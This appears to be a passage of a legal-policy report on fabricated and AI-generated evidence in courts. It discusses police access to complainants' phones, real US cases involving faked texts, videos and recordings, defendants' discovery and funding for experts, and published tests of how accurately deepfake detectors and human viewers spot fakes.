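The officer must not put undue pressure on the user and must explain in writing what information police want, why, and what they will do with it. The notice must also tell the user that she may refuse, and that the investigation will not end "merely because" she does. These provisions came into force in November 2022. The Home Office's *Circular 007/2022* (2022) links them to a government promise, made in a review of rape cases, to limit requests for victims' data. Before Parliament passed the Act, Big Brother Watch (2021) and ten other groups, including specialists in women's and victims' rights, had sought tighter limits, under which police could extract data only where strictly necessary and users could have a request reviewed.

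The word "merely" still allows prosecutors to drop a case for lack of evidence after a complainant refuses to hand over her phone. If the accused says that a voice message is a clone and only the phone can settle the matter, prosecutors may conclude that they cannot prove the charge without it. The complainant would then have little reason to feel that she had been free to refuse. The Act also does not change other legal powers to seize devices or order their production.

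### Fabricated messages used against victims

Melissa Sims called the police in November 2024 because, she says, her boyfriend had ransacked her home in Florida. He told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him, and they arrested her. A judge ordered her to stay away from him. Months later police arrested her again, over texts that appeared to show her insulting him. She spent one day in jail according to WFTV, a local television station, and two according to *'No one verified the evidence'* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026). She says that phone company records later proved she had not sent the texts. Prosecutors dropped the charge over the texts after eight months, and in December 2025 a jury acquitted her of battery.

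Sims says that her former boyfriend used AI. The reports offer no proof, and LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* reports that the man, in what appears to be the same case, denies making the text. The woman told LaGrone that nobody produced the original text, only screenshots. Screenshots can be faked without AI. Police could have asked for the phone that received the message, or for the phone company's records, before arresting anyone.

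Lisa Chase's case in Colorado involved no AI. The Gazette's *Texts led to felony stalking charges against Colorado Springs woman* describes how police arrested her four times, starting in November 2022, based on screenshots of texts. The texts seemed to show her repeatedly threatening her former boyfriend and his new girlfriend, in breach of a protection order. Her own lawyers advised her to consider pleading guilty.

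An investigator Chase had hired copied the data from her devices and found no trace of the texting app used to send the messages. Subpoenas to the app's owner and others then connected the app to computers that the new girlfriend had used. Prosecutors dropped the case after nearly 13 months and charged the girlfriend. By then Chase had spent more than $60,000. She had hesitated to give her phone to an arresting officer, and police later said they had difficulty checking her story without access to it.

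Nothing in the report suggests that Chase had been a victim of abuse, but an abuser could use the same method. In each case the person with the suspect messages was legally the victim. A rule that let every complainant keep their phone out of court would protect a woman like the one in *McFarland*, but also someone who had faked the messages. Judges usually cannot tell whether the complainant faked the messages when they decide who may examine the phone.

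Women have been accused of this kind of fabrication too. The Spokesman-Review reports that prosecutors in Washington State charged a woman with framing her former boyfriend by sending herself threatening messages. He had been arrested in December 2025 and released on a $250,000 bond with a GPS monitor. The allegations against her remain unproven.

The risk may be greater in civil hearings, where there may be no police investigation. In Local 10's *South Florida woman says casual dating connection led to years-long stalking ordeal* (2026), a Florida woman says a man she had briefly dated obtained a stalking injunction against her by accusing her of sending thousands of messages from fake numbers. She denies it, and the report rests largely on her account. These cases all involve written messages. Doughty Street Chambers warns that defendants may also offer deepfakes to discredit complainants,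 which would be harder to disprove because a phone company can show whether it carried a text, but not whether a private conversation took place.

### When the original phone is lost

Suppose a thief takes the woman's phone before police can copy it. She had already sent the voicemail to her sister through a messaging app, and the phone company has deleted its copy. The sister's file has the audio but not the original's metadata.

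Under the low standard, the prosecution can probably still play it, because the woman can testify that the sister's copy sounds like the message she heard and that the voice is her former husband's. The best-evidence rule also allows the copy, because the prosecution did not lose the original in bad faith.

Suppose the defendant can show that the victim paid for a voice-cloning service the week before the call. She says she used it to narrate videos for work. Under the low standard, the judge would still admit the message, because a reasonable jury could accept her explanation. The UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes a stricter two-step test in a 2025 draft of federal Rule 901(c). The defendant would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that AI had fabricated the message, and the payment might be enough. The prosecution would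 then have to persuade the judge that the message is more likely than not genuine.

An examiner could search the phone for the cloned audio, but if the phone is unavailable, the prosecution needs other evidence. The best would be a phone company log showing a call from his number at the right time and about as long as the message. She could still have faked the number or used his phone, but that would be much more elaborate than cloning a voice at home. The time her sister received the copy would help a little. Because this is a preponderance question, the judge could also read the sister's statement to police, even if the hearsay rule kept it from the jury. The judge would probably admit the message if the prosecution had the log, but might well exclude it otherwise. If the message is excluded and there is no other proof, the prosecutor would probably have to drop the case.

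If he offers only a denial, the two-step test should leave her no worse off than the low standard, as long as judges do not accept that as enough at the first step. Under the stricter New York approach in *M.S.*, she might have to prove more, but she would be better placed than the agency in that case because she can testify about the message and her sister can testify about keeping the file.

The loss of the phone hurts whichever of them is telling the truth. If the message is genuine, a higher standard penalizes her for a theft she did not commit. If it is a clone, the low standard leaves an innocent man to persuade jurors that a voice they find convincing is not his. The higher standard would also help a guilty man who had destroyed the phone himself, unless the judge held that against him. The smashed phones in the Edmonton woman's box suggest that this would happen.

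## Fabricated recordings that reached police, prosecutors and courts

The former husband's voicemail is an invented example, but real fabrications have led to a federal indictment, appeared among the exhibits in a California lawsuit and forced a Maryland principal to leave his school. As far as the records show, no opposing lawyer exposed any of them by invoking the authentication rules.

### An indictment in Texas

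An informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person because of it, according to a Federal Judicial Center memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had asked federal judges whether anyone had challenged evidence before them as a deepfake. Only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen such a challenge. One of those 15 described this case, and the Center's researchers traced it in the court records.

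The government later moved, without explanation, to dismiss the charges against the innocent person. The docket of that case contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in a separate case, *United States v. Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas. The details emerged in open court only at his sentencing (the transcript is dated 21 January 2026), when it was already beyond dispute that the evidence was false.

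The informant supplied the material, and the prosecutors who took it to a grand jury evidently believed it. There is no record of what first exposed the fabrication. Someone in the government must have found out well before the sentencing, because the obstruction case has a 2025 case number.

Nobody has shown that the informant used AI. Press coverage has called the material a deepfake, but the Center's researchers describe it only as "false" and "falsified". He could have staged a conversation, edited a genuine recording or lied about when and where a recording was made. The case shows that some kind of fabricated recording can get past federal prosecutors, but it isn't evidence that deepfakes are producing indictments.

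The authentication rules did not protect the accused because they do not bind grand juries. A grand jury meets without a judge or a defence lawyer in the room, hears the prosecution's evidence, and needs only probable cause to indict. Under *United States v. Williams* (1992), federal prosecutors do not have to show it evidence that favours the suspect.

An informant's recording is also hard to check. Informants may lie for money or a lighter sentence, so investigators look for corroboration, and a recording is often the best they can get. But if the informant made the recording, it is only as trustworthy as he is. Agents can reduce the risk by supplying the recording device and collecting it right after the meeting. The memorandum does not describe how the government obtained the Texas recording.

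### The witness video in Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a civil housing suit in Alameda County, California. In March 2025, the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) and filed videos that seemed to show witnesses supporting their case. According to Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, she came to suspect that someone had used generative AI to create or alter nine of the exhibits.

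The most obvious fabrications were two videos of a woman identified as Geri Haas. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge's observations that the speaker was monotone, did not pause where a person would, used odd words and seemed "generally robotic". Her mouth did not match her words. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face that hardly moved apart from the lips, and an abrupt cut after which the movements repeated.

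The judge could also compare them with another video of Haas that the plaintiffs had filed, which appeared to show a real interaction. EDRM, an organisation that publishes on electronic evidence, reproduces the passage in which she contrasted it with the other two. Few judges will have such a video for comparison. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones, one of the plaintiffs, mentioned that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. This meant that those witnesses could not confirm in court what they had supposedly said, though it is not in itself a sign of AI.

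On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves in sworn declarations. Mendones tried to shift the blame to Haas. In response, the judge cited the file's metadata, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her point that Apple's own AI features need an iPhone 15 Pro or later. This is the weakest part of her reasoning. It rules out the phone's built-in tools, but someone could have made the video on a website and copied it to the phone, or edited the metadata. The looping footage and the comparison with the genuine clip are much stronger evidence that the video was fake, though they do not show who made it.

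Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* reports that the judge dismissed the case with prejudice on 9 September 2025, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. According to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*, she considered a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe. That November, she refused the plaintiffs' request to reconsider.

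Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone except the plaintiffs vouched for the videos. The fake was poor, and the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* attributes its discovery to the obsolete technology used to make it. *Mendones* is therefore a bad guide to how many fakes courts receive, because a judge who watches a convincing fake has no reason to order anyone to explain it.

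### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024 a recording emailed to a few staff members at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, spread through the school and then across social media. In it, a voice that sounded like the principal's made racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal said the voice was not his, but many people believed it was. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats. Written testimony on the Maryland General Assembly's website cites a BBC report on the case, "The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community".

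Baltimore County police linked the email account that had sent the recording to the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been questioning about a payment from school funds. They also said that he had searched for AI tools on the school's network. Two outside analysts agreed that the recording was not genuine. One found traces of AI-generated speech that a person had edited afterwards, adding background noise, and the other concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together.

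Police arrested the athletic director in April 2024, about three months after the recording appeared. A year later he entered an Alford plea to disrupting a school, a misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. In an Alford plea, a defendant does not admit the offence but accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict. The principal never faced a criminal charge, but he did not return to Pikesville.

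The analysts could say that the recording was false, but the account records mattered at least as much because they pointed to a person with a motive. Police can demand such records from companies, and they had reason to because they were treating the principal as a possible victim. If the recording had contained a threat, they might have investigated him instead.

### Getting the original file

If the voicemail is a clone and prosecutors have charged the former husband, he first needs the file itself. In federal court, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a defendant inspect and copy, on request, recordings and data that the government holds, if the government plans to use them in its main case at trial or they are material to his defence. The rule makes no exception for deepfakes, and the reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules told the committee that a fake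 video would be subject to the same disclosure requirements as any other video. State rules differ, and some require less disclosure.

The government can hand over only what it has, so if police saved a screenshot or a copy that someone had forwarded through a messaging app, the defendant gets that. The original may still be on the complainant's phone, but the Ohio and Michigan courts have limited how much of that phone the defence can see.

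A defendant can also use a subpoena, a court order to produce evidence, against a company or another person. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), he must describe the material specifically and show that it is relevant and admissible. That is hard if he suspects that a voice-cloning service made the message but does not know which one. The Stored Communications Act also generally bars email and messaging providers from giving the contents of a customer's messages to a private party, even under a defence subpoena, while police can obtain them with a warrant. Defendants can still seek records that reveal no contents, such as the times of calls and log-ins. An innocent man could therefore show that no call left his phone that evening, but he could not make an email provider reveal a message in which his former wife discussed the clone.

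Federal courts will cover the cost of serving a subpoena on a necessary witness if the defendant cannot pay, but an examiner who can interpret the subpoenaed records costs much more. Time is also a problem, because most American convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant in jail awaiting trial may have to choose between a plea offer that sends him home now and waiting several months for records that might clear him.

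### What prosecutors must disclose

Prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, whether or not he asks for it. The Supreme Court established this duty in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), extended it to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness in *Giglio v. United States* (1972), and held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that it covers what the police working on the case know. If a police analyst doubts that a voicemail is authentic, the defence must be told, even if the analyst never told the prosecutor. The duty also covers payments to an informant and any record of lying.

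A defendant who says that a recording is fake needs prosecutors to investigate as well as disclose, but the duty does little to make them investigate. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court said that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test, and that losing evidence that might have helped the defence does not violate due process unless police acted in bad faith. If nobody tests the voicemail, there is no result to disclose. A defendant who can't afford to commission the test himself depends on the people who charged him choosing to do it.

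The duty also comes too late for many defendants. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea agreement, evidence that undermines their witnesses. Someone in the position of the accused in Texas could plead guilty without learning about an informant's history. Prosecutors can also often keep an informant's identity secret, although *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) requires them to reveal it when it would help the defence or is needed for a fair trial.

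Under *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), due process forbids prosecutors to use evidence they know is false or to leave it uncorrected. The rule would cover a prosecutor who learned halfway through a trial that a voicemail in evidence was a voice clone. It usually does not help the defendant when the fake has deceived the prosecutor too, which is the more likely case with a good deepfake.

### Paying for an expert

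A defendant who cannot afford an expert can ask the court to pay for one. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires the state to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity will be a significant issue at trial. Courts have often extended this right to other kinds of expert, but a defendant must usually show a specific need. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the Court upheld the refusal of fingerprint and ballistics experts to a defendant who had offered little more than a belief that they would help.

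That requirement is hard to meet for someone who alleges a deepfake, because the best reason to suspect a particular file is often something only an examiner would notice. A lawyer who tells the judge only that the voice "may be AI" has offered about as much as Caldwell's lawyer did. A poor defendant may therefore need an expert's help to justify asking the court for one.

Under the federal Criminal Justice Act, a defence lawyer can apply for an expert without telling the prosecution, and the judge must authorise one if the service is necessary and the defendant cannot pay. The Act caps the fee at $2,400, a figure that rises with federal pay. To exceed the cap, the court must find that the work was unusual in character or length, and the appeals court's chief judge must approve the payment. Delfino estimated that a forensic examination would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a serious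 challenge to a recording would often depend on that exception. Most criminal defendants are in state courts, where funding varies.

A lawyer also has to know what funding and which expert to ask for. Anthony Ray Hinton's trial lawyer in Alabama wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for a firearms expert, and hired one he knew to be inadequate. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that this mistake fell below the standard the Constitution requires of a lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2015, after new tests failed to match the bullets to the gun and Hinton had spent nearly thirty years on death row. Synthetic speech analysis is a much newer field than firearms examination, and few appointed lawyers will know who is competent in it.

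Expert evidence can also come too late. In *Freedman Normand Friedland LLP v. Cyrulnik*, a civil case in New York that another judge described to the Federal Judicial Center, the parties disputed whether AI had generated or altered a video. The expert report supporting the challenge was late, and the court's order gave little guidance on how to decide such a dispute. Criminal courts also set deadlines for experts, and a defendant who must first obtain funding has less time to meet them.

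Some fakes can be exposed without an expert. One judge gave the Center the example of a challenge to a picture that showed a man in a place he had never visited. The former husband might prove that he was on a night shift without his phone when the call came in, which would require a subpoena to his employer. However, two of the eight judges who had required some initial showing from the challenger wanted expert evidence, and such proof would not satisfy them. This approach also works only if the forger made a factual mistake. Someone who knows the target's routine can choose an evening when he was at home alone.

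Matthewman, in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, argues from a judge's perspective that the federal rules of evidence and procedure are insufficient for AI-generated or AI-enhanced evidence. Lack of money seems a more urgent problem for poor defendants. A stricter rule on authenticity would help the former husband only after he had produced some reason to doubt the voicemail, and he may be unable to afford that.

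### Penalties for fabricated evidence

People who fabricate evidence can be charged with obstruction of justice, the Texas informant's offence, or with perjury if they lie under oath. Under federal law, falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to twenty years in prison. A defendant who offers a fake in his own defence risks the same charges, and a longer sentence if the jury convicts him anyway.

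The sanction in *Mendones* would be hard to apply in a criminal trial. The judge could end that case because the plaintiffs had filed the videos themselves. In a prosecution, the government brings the case, and a complainant or informant who supplies a fake is a witness, not a party. A judge who discovers the fake can exclude it, but the prosecution may continue with its other evidence.

Prosecutors also decide whether to charge the fabricator, and sometimes the decision falls to the same office that relied on the fake. That office may hesitate, because a public case would reveal its mistake and cast doubt on other cases built on the same informant. The government deserves credit for bringing the Texas prosecution, though it did not explain the dismissal of the innocent person's case.

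A conviction for obstruction does little to repair the damage. Prosecutors have absolute immunity from civil suits over charging decisions, and under *Rehberg v. Paulk* (2012) grand jury witnesses have it for their testimony. The federal Hyde Amendment lets some defendants who win recover their legal fees, but only if the government's position was vexatious, frivolous or in bad faith. A prosecutor deceived by a convincing fake has not acted in any of these ways. The law also excludes defendants with publicly funded lawyers.

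A defendant who learns only after his conviction that a recording was fake can ask for a new trial. In federal court, he has three years from the verdict to file a motion based on newly discovered evidence, and he must usually show that he could not have found the evidence earlier with reasonable diligence. The prosecution may reply that he had the recording before trial and could have had it tested. Judges do not always excuse a defendant who could not afford testing. He also has no constitutional right to a free lawyer once his first appeal is over.

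## Tests of deepfake detectors, human viewers and file records

Testing can sometimes show whether a recording is real, as it did in the Pikesville case. But a judge who tells a convicted defendant that he could have had a recording tested is assuming that the test would have given him an answer. Detection programs are much less accurate on material from the internet than on older research collections, and people who have only the file to go on often do little better than chance.

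### What an examiner can look at

An examiner can start by checking the image itself for traces of a generator. Many generators work on a small version of a picture and then enlarge it, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail that a camera would not produce. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that different kinds of generator leave different patterns, and that swapping a face into a real picture leaves another. A known pattern is good evidence that a generator made at least part of the image. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the image is real, because the generator may be too new for anyone to have studied, or copying may have destroyed the fine detail. Synthetic speech can carry similar traces, with the same limits.

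Physical mistakes, such as a mouth that moves out of step with the words or a shadow that falls the wrong way, are easier to explain to a jury. Judge Kolakowski relied on mistakes of this kind in *Mendones*. They are strong evidence when nothing innocent explains them, but real footage can look wrong too. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, used lip movement as a main test when they sorted suspicious files into real and fake. Team members still confused videos dubbed into another language with videos in which AI had changed the mouth.

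A video file's structure and metadata provide evidence separate from the picture. Each camera app, editing program and messaging service arranges the parts of a file in its own way, so an examiner can compare a disputed file with others from the same model of phone. The metadata may give a date, a device and sometimes a place. Together, the structure and metadata can show that a file did not come straight from the phone, contrary to a witness's claim, or that editing software saved it after the alleged event, but they rarely show why. For example, a woman who trims a long clip before sending it to the police leaves traces of editing in a genuine recording. If the clip went through a messaging app, its structure may identify only the app.

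Chandra and colleagues settled many of their cases by searching the web for the earliest version of a picture or comparing a short clip with the full-length original, without examining the pixels. These methods work well for a politician's speech, but they would not have helped in *Amyda*, where the prosecution had one copy of an unpublished video.

An expert may combine all of this into an opinion. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), from an association of American court leaders, says that the expert can call the evidence authentic or altered depending on the irregularities found. An opinion that evidence was altered can deserve more confidence than an opinion that it is authentic, because one clear irregularity can prove alteration, while finding none usually shows only that the available tests didn't detect any. NAPCO puts the cost at a few hundred dollars for hourly advice and several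 thousand for a project. These figures are well below Delfino's estimate, but a project could still exceed the federal fee cap for a poor defendant's expert.

### Signed content credentials

Technology and media companies have tried a different approach, recording a file's history from its creation. Their main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. When a camera or program that supports the standard creates a file, it computes a hash of the contents, writes a short record of what made the file, and signs both with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature later. A program that edits the file can add its own signed entry. If somebody changes the contents without adding one, the hash no longer matches them.

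A valid credential is good evidence that the holder of a particular key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since. It can cover more than the hash certificates that courts already accept, because its record can start when the camera makes the file rather than when a technician copies it. Some AI generators also sign their output, and the credential can then identify the file as synthetic. But a camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene, and a credential does not have to identify who held the camera.

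Watermarking tools such as Google's SynthID hide a signal in the picture or sound itself as the generator produces it. Finding the signal is strong evidence that AI was involved, but an examiner can conclude little from its absence, because other companies' generators do not add it.

Missing provenance does not show that an item is fake. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that provenance schemes depend on companies choosing to adopt them, and that a vast amount of unmarked material is already in circulation. Most of the recordings that victims bring to court will have no credential, either because the phone never made one or because the file lost it before it reached court. The sister's copy of the voicemail in the earlier example would have none, whether or not the message was real. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose* that labelling schemes may also lead people to make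 the opposite mistake and trust whatever carries no label.

People can have good reasons to remove the record from a file. *Video's Day in Court*, a 2025 report from the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, notes that human rights experts have asked developers to consider witnesses and whistleblowers whose lives could be in danger if a file identified them. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has a similar reason to strip the location from her photographs, and doing so would count against her if courts came to treat incomplete records as suspicious.

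### Detectors on material from outside the laboratory

A detector is a program trained on labelled examples of real and fake media. It gives each new file a score, and the developer or user picks a cut-off above which the file counts as fake. Researchers often report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

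Deepfake detectors can score higher on laboratory collections than on material from the internet. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one detector with an AUC of around 99% on two standard collections and 80 to 81% on one that researchers gathered from the internet.

For Deepfake-Eval-2024, an early large test of deepfake detectors, Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users had flagged during 2024 as possibly AI-generated. The files came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious media. A team of seven labelled the items and discarded those they could not classify. Nine free detectors that had scored AUCs of 87% to 100% on their developers' own test data scored 43% to 63% on this material.

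Paid tools did better. The best one for each type of media was right on 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped set some of the labels used to score the tools. When the team could not trace a clip, they labelled it fake only if it had audible oddities and at least two commercial detectors had called it fake. When the best image tool called an image fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Among audio detectors that the team had retrained on part of the collection, accuracy was about 7% lower when the speech was not English, which matters when a disputed recording is in another language.

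Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. They infer this from how rarely a second reviewer disagreed with the first, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. The reviewers could also look up where a file had come from.

The same detection method can give very different results depending on how it is set up. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of a simple image detector that had done poorly in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its accuracy rose by 18 percentage points to 81%, almost matching the best paid tool. A judge applying Rule 702 therefore needs to know how well the expert's own version of a detector works, since a published score for a method with the same name may not apply to it.

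Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, taken from a database of political deepfakes. The collection includes authentic images that people had wrongly called fake, so it is closer than most to a court dispute over whether a genuine recording is fake. The best free detector from a university or government had an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better but still had trouble, especially with video. Carefully choosing the cut-off score for calling an item fake improved the results, but Lin and colleagues think this takes more expertise than an ordinary user has.

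### Two tests from 2026

Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 tools on the same 100 deliberately difficult images in a test published in July 2026. The 79 fakes included swapped faces, stills from AI video and real photographs edited by a phone's AI, and 78 of the 100 images were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The table shows the results for the five commercial detectors, two general-purpose AI models and one free detector.

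| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini (general AI model) | 41 of 79 | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (general AI model) | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| dima806 (free detector) | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 |

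The last row shows how accuracy figures can mislead. The free detector was right on 81 of the 100 images, more than any commercial tool except the top two, but it called almost every image fake. A program that called every image fake would have scored 79% on the same collection. In court, the free detector would wrongly label as fake nearly every genuine photograph a victim brought.

Hive's AUC was 90%, so its scores separated real from fake quite well, but at the standard cut-off it caught fewer than a third of the fakes. A lower cut-off would catch more fakes and probably flag some real files as fake. An expert who adjusts the cut-off after seeing the disputed file's score is choosing whether the file is classed as fake, so the court should find out when the expert set the cut-off.

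The false-alarm rates in the last column are rough because the collection has only 21 genuine images. A tool that raised no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag as many as about 13% of genuine images overall. Deshmukh and colleagues call the collection a stress test and say that it cannot show how accurate a tool would be in ordinary use.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) tested detectors on newer video. It used 271 real clips, each of one person speaking, for instance to a webcam or at a podium, and 2,420 matching fakes made with seven recent generators. Unlike the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024, these were made in a laboratory, but the generators were publicly available. Nine research detectors had AUCs of 76 to 94% on an older collection and 44 to 70% on this one. One of them had an AUC of 93% on clips from one generator and 27% on clips from another, Google's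 Veo 3.1. An AUC that far below 50% means that the detector usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the detectors' training data, since all nine were trained on a collection published in 2019. When they retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, its AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%, although the training included no Veo clips. Retraining on a second generator hardly changed the average AUC across all seven generators, and a third lowered it. Detectors can evidently catch up, but users cannot tell in advance which generators an update will cover. The team did not test any commercial tools, which companies may update more often.

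These collections are full of politicians, celebrities and people talking to a camera. None looks much like the evidence in a criminal trial, such as the bedroom video in *Amyda* or doorbell footage of a car. An error rate that an expert quotes from one of them may therefore be too high or too low for the exhibit.

### The warnings from OpenAI and Meta

The federal evidence rules committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). The group Lawyers for Civil Justice wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee's October symposium was to consider whether the draft rules on deepfakes and on machine-generated findings are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

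On the same day, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the federal judiciary that there may be no scientific method that exposes every AI fake, even if the technology keeps improving, according to *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026), a report in 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for American courts.

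Both companies build generators, so they know how quickly the output is improving. They also have a stake in whether the law expects courts or the makers of generators to catch fakes. The 2026 tests are consistent with OpenAI's technical warning. The retraining experiment gives some hope of detecting fakes from generators that researchers can get samples from, but a court needs an answer about one particular file, often without knowing which generator might have made it.

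If OpenAI is right, courts should be slow to demand a detector result from either side. Judges who want expert evidence before they take a deepfake claim further may be asking an innocent defendant for proof that nobody can produce if the fake is good. They may also be asking a victim with a genuine recording for a certification that no expert can give.

### What a flagged result means: an illustrative calculation

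Even a good detector can mislead a judge who does not consider how common fakes are. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. If 10 of 1,000 exhibits are fake, the detector flags 9 of the fakes and 99 of the 990 genuine exhibits, so about 8% of the flagged exhibits (9 of 108) are fake. If 500 of the 1,000 are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine exhibits, so 90% of the flagged exhibits are fake.

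This detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine items, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by nine. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and even odds become 9 to 1.

These invented rates are fair to real products. Reality Defender, for example, caught 84% of the fakes in VendorBench-100 and wrongly flagged about 10% of the genuine images, which gives almost the same multiplier.

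An expert who says a flagged voicemail is "90% likely to be fake" because the detector is 90% accurate is assuming that half of all such voicemails are fake. The expert can properly testify about how much more often the tool flags fakes than genuine recordings of the same kind. The probability that the voicemail was fake before the test depends on the other evidence, such as whether the former wife had paid for a voice-cloning service, and weighing that evidence is not the examiner's job.

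Nobody knows what share of exhibits are fake. The Federal Judicial Center's survey counted judges who had seen a deepfake challenge, not the number of fake exhibits. The share is probably small, which makes routine screening a bad idea. The Visual Evidence Lab's report cites a Justice Department estimate that about 80% of criminal cases in 2016 included video. If a detector were run on all of that video, most of the recordings it flagged would be genuine. Many would come from victims, and each flag would give the defence something to dispute. A detector is more useful when someone already has a specific reason to doubt a file.

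When fakes are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high catch rate. A second hypothetical detector catches only 70% of fakes but wrongly flags just 1% of genuine exhibits. If 1 in 100 exhibits is fake, about 41% of those it flags would be fake, compared with 8% for the first detector.

Prosecutors may also want to offer a clean result as proof that a recording is real. If half the items tested are fake, 10% of those the first detector passes are fake. In the same mix, if a tool caught only 35% of fakes, as TruthScan did, 39% of the items it passed would be fake even if it never flagged a genuine one. A second tool adds less assurance than the arithmetic suggests if both learned from similar examples, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

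### How well people recognise fakes

Human viewers are not a dependable check on detection software. Shykula and colleagues showed short silent clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, in 232 sessions of 30 clips each. The volunteers did not know that half the clips were fake, and they could replay each one up to ten times. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes from newer generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two older collections. Shykula and colleagues also cite a review of 56 earlier studies that put human performance near chance.

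The volunteers recognised 76% of the real clips and mistook the other 24% for fakes. They spotted only 25% of the fakes from one generator, so they apparently could not tell those fakes from real footage. That generator's fakes were among the easier ones for several detectors, which were picking up traces that people could not see.

A viewer's opinion that a clip is fake roughly doubles the odds that it is, whereas the hypothetical detector in the calculation above multiplied them by nine. A juror's impression that a video "looks wrong" is therefore weak evidence. However, the volunteers saw only five seconds of silent video, while jurors also hear sound and testimony. The study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier had the same limit.

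### Mock jurors, warnings and expert testimony

Those studies asked people to label clips, which is not what a jury does. There seems to be no published experiment in which mock jurors saw a deepfake offered as trial evidence, heard a warning or an expert, and reached a verdict. The Visual Evidence Lab's report, which came out of an April 2025 meeting of lawyers, scholars and forensic experts, calls for such research on how jurors should assess video.

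The closest evidence concerns genuine video. According to the report, viewers judge an action as more deliberate when they see it in slow motion, and they judge a police officer's conduct differently depending on whether the footage comes from a body camera or a dashboard camera. Lawyers' opening statements about a video also affect what jurors see in it. An expert who points to a strange shadow may well have a similar effect, whether or not the shadow means anything, but this is an untested guess.

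Judges' instructions meant to correct these errors have had mixed results, both for video and for eyewitness testimony. Maura Grossman, a researcher on law and AI, said in an article by Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal information, that too much warning about deepfakes could make jurors cynical about all evidence, including legitimate evidence. She does not want jurors left without guidance either, because they might start examining evidence too closely for flaws. This is an expert's judgment, not an experimental result, but the volunteers doubted one real clip in four, which suggests that people are already suspicious enough.

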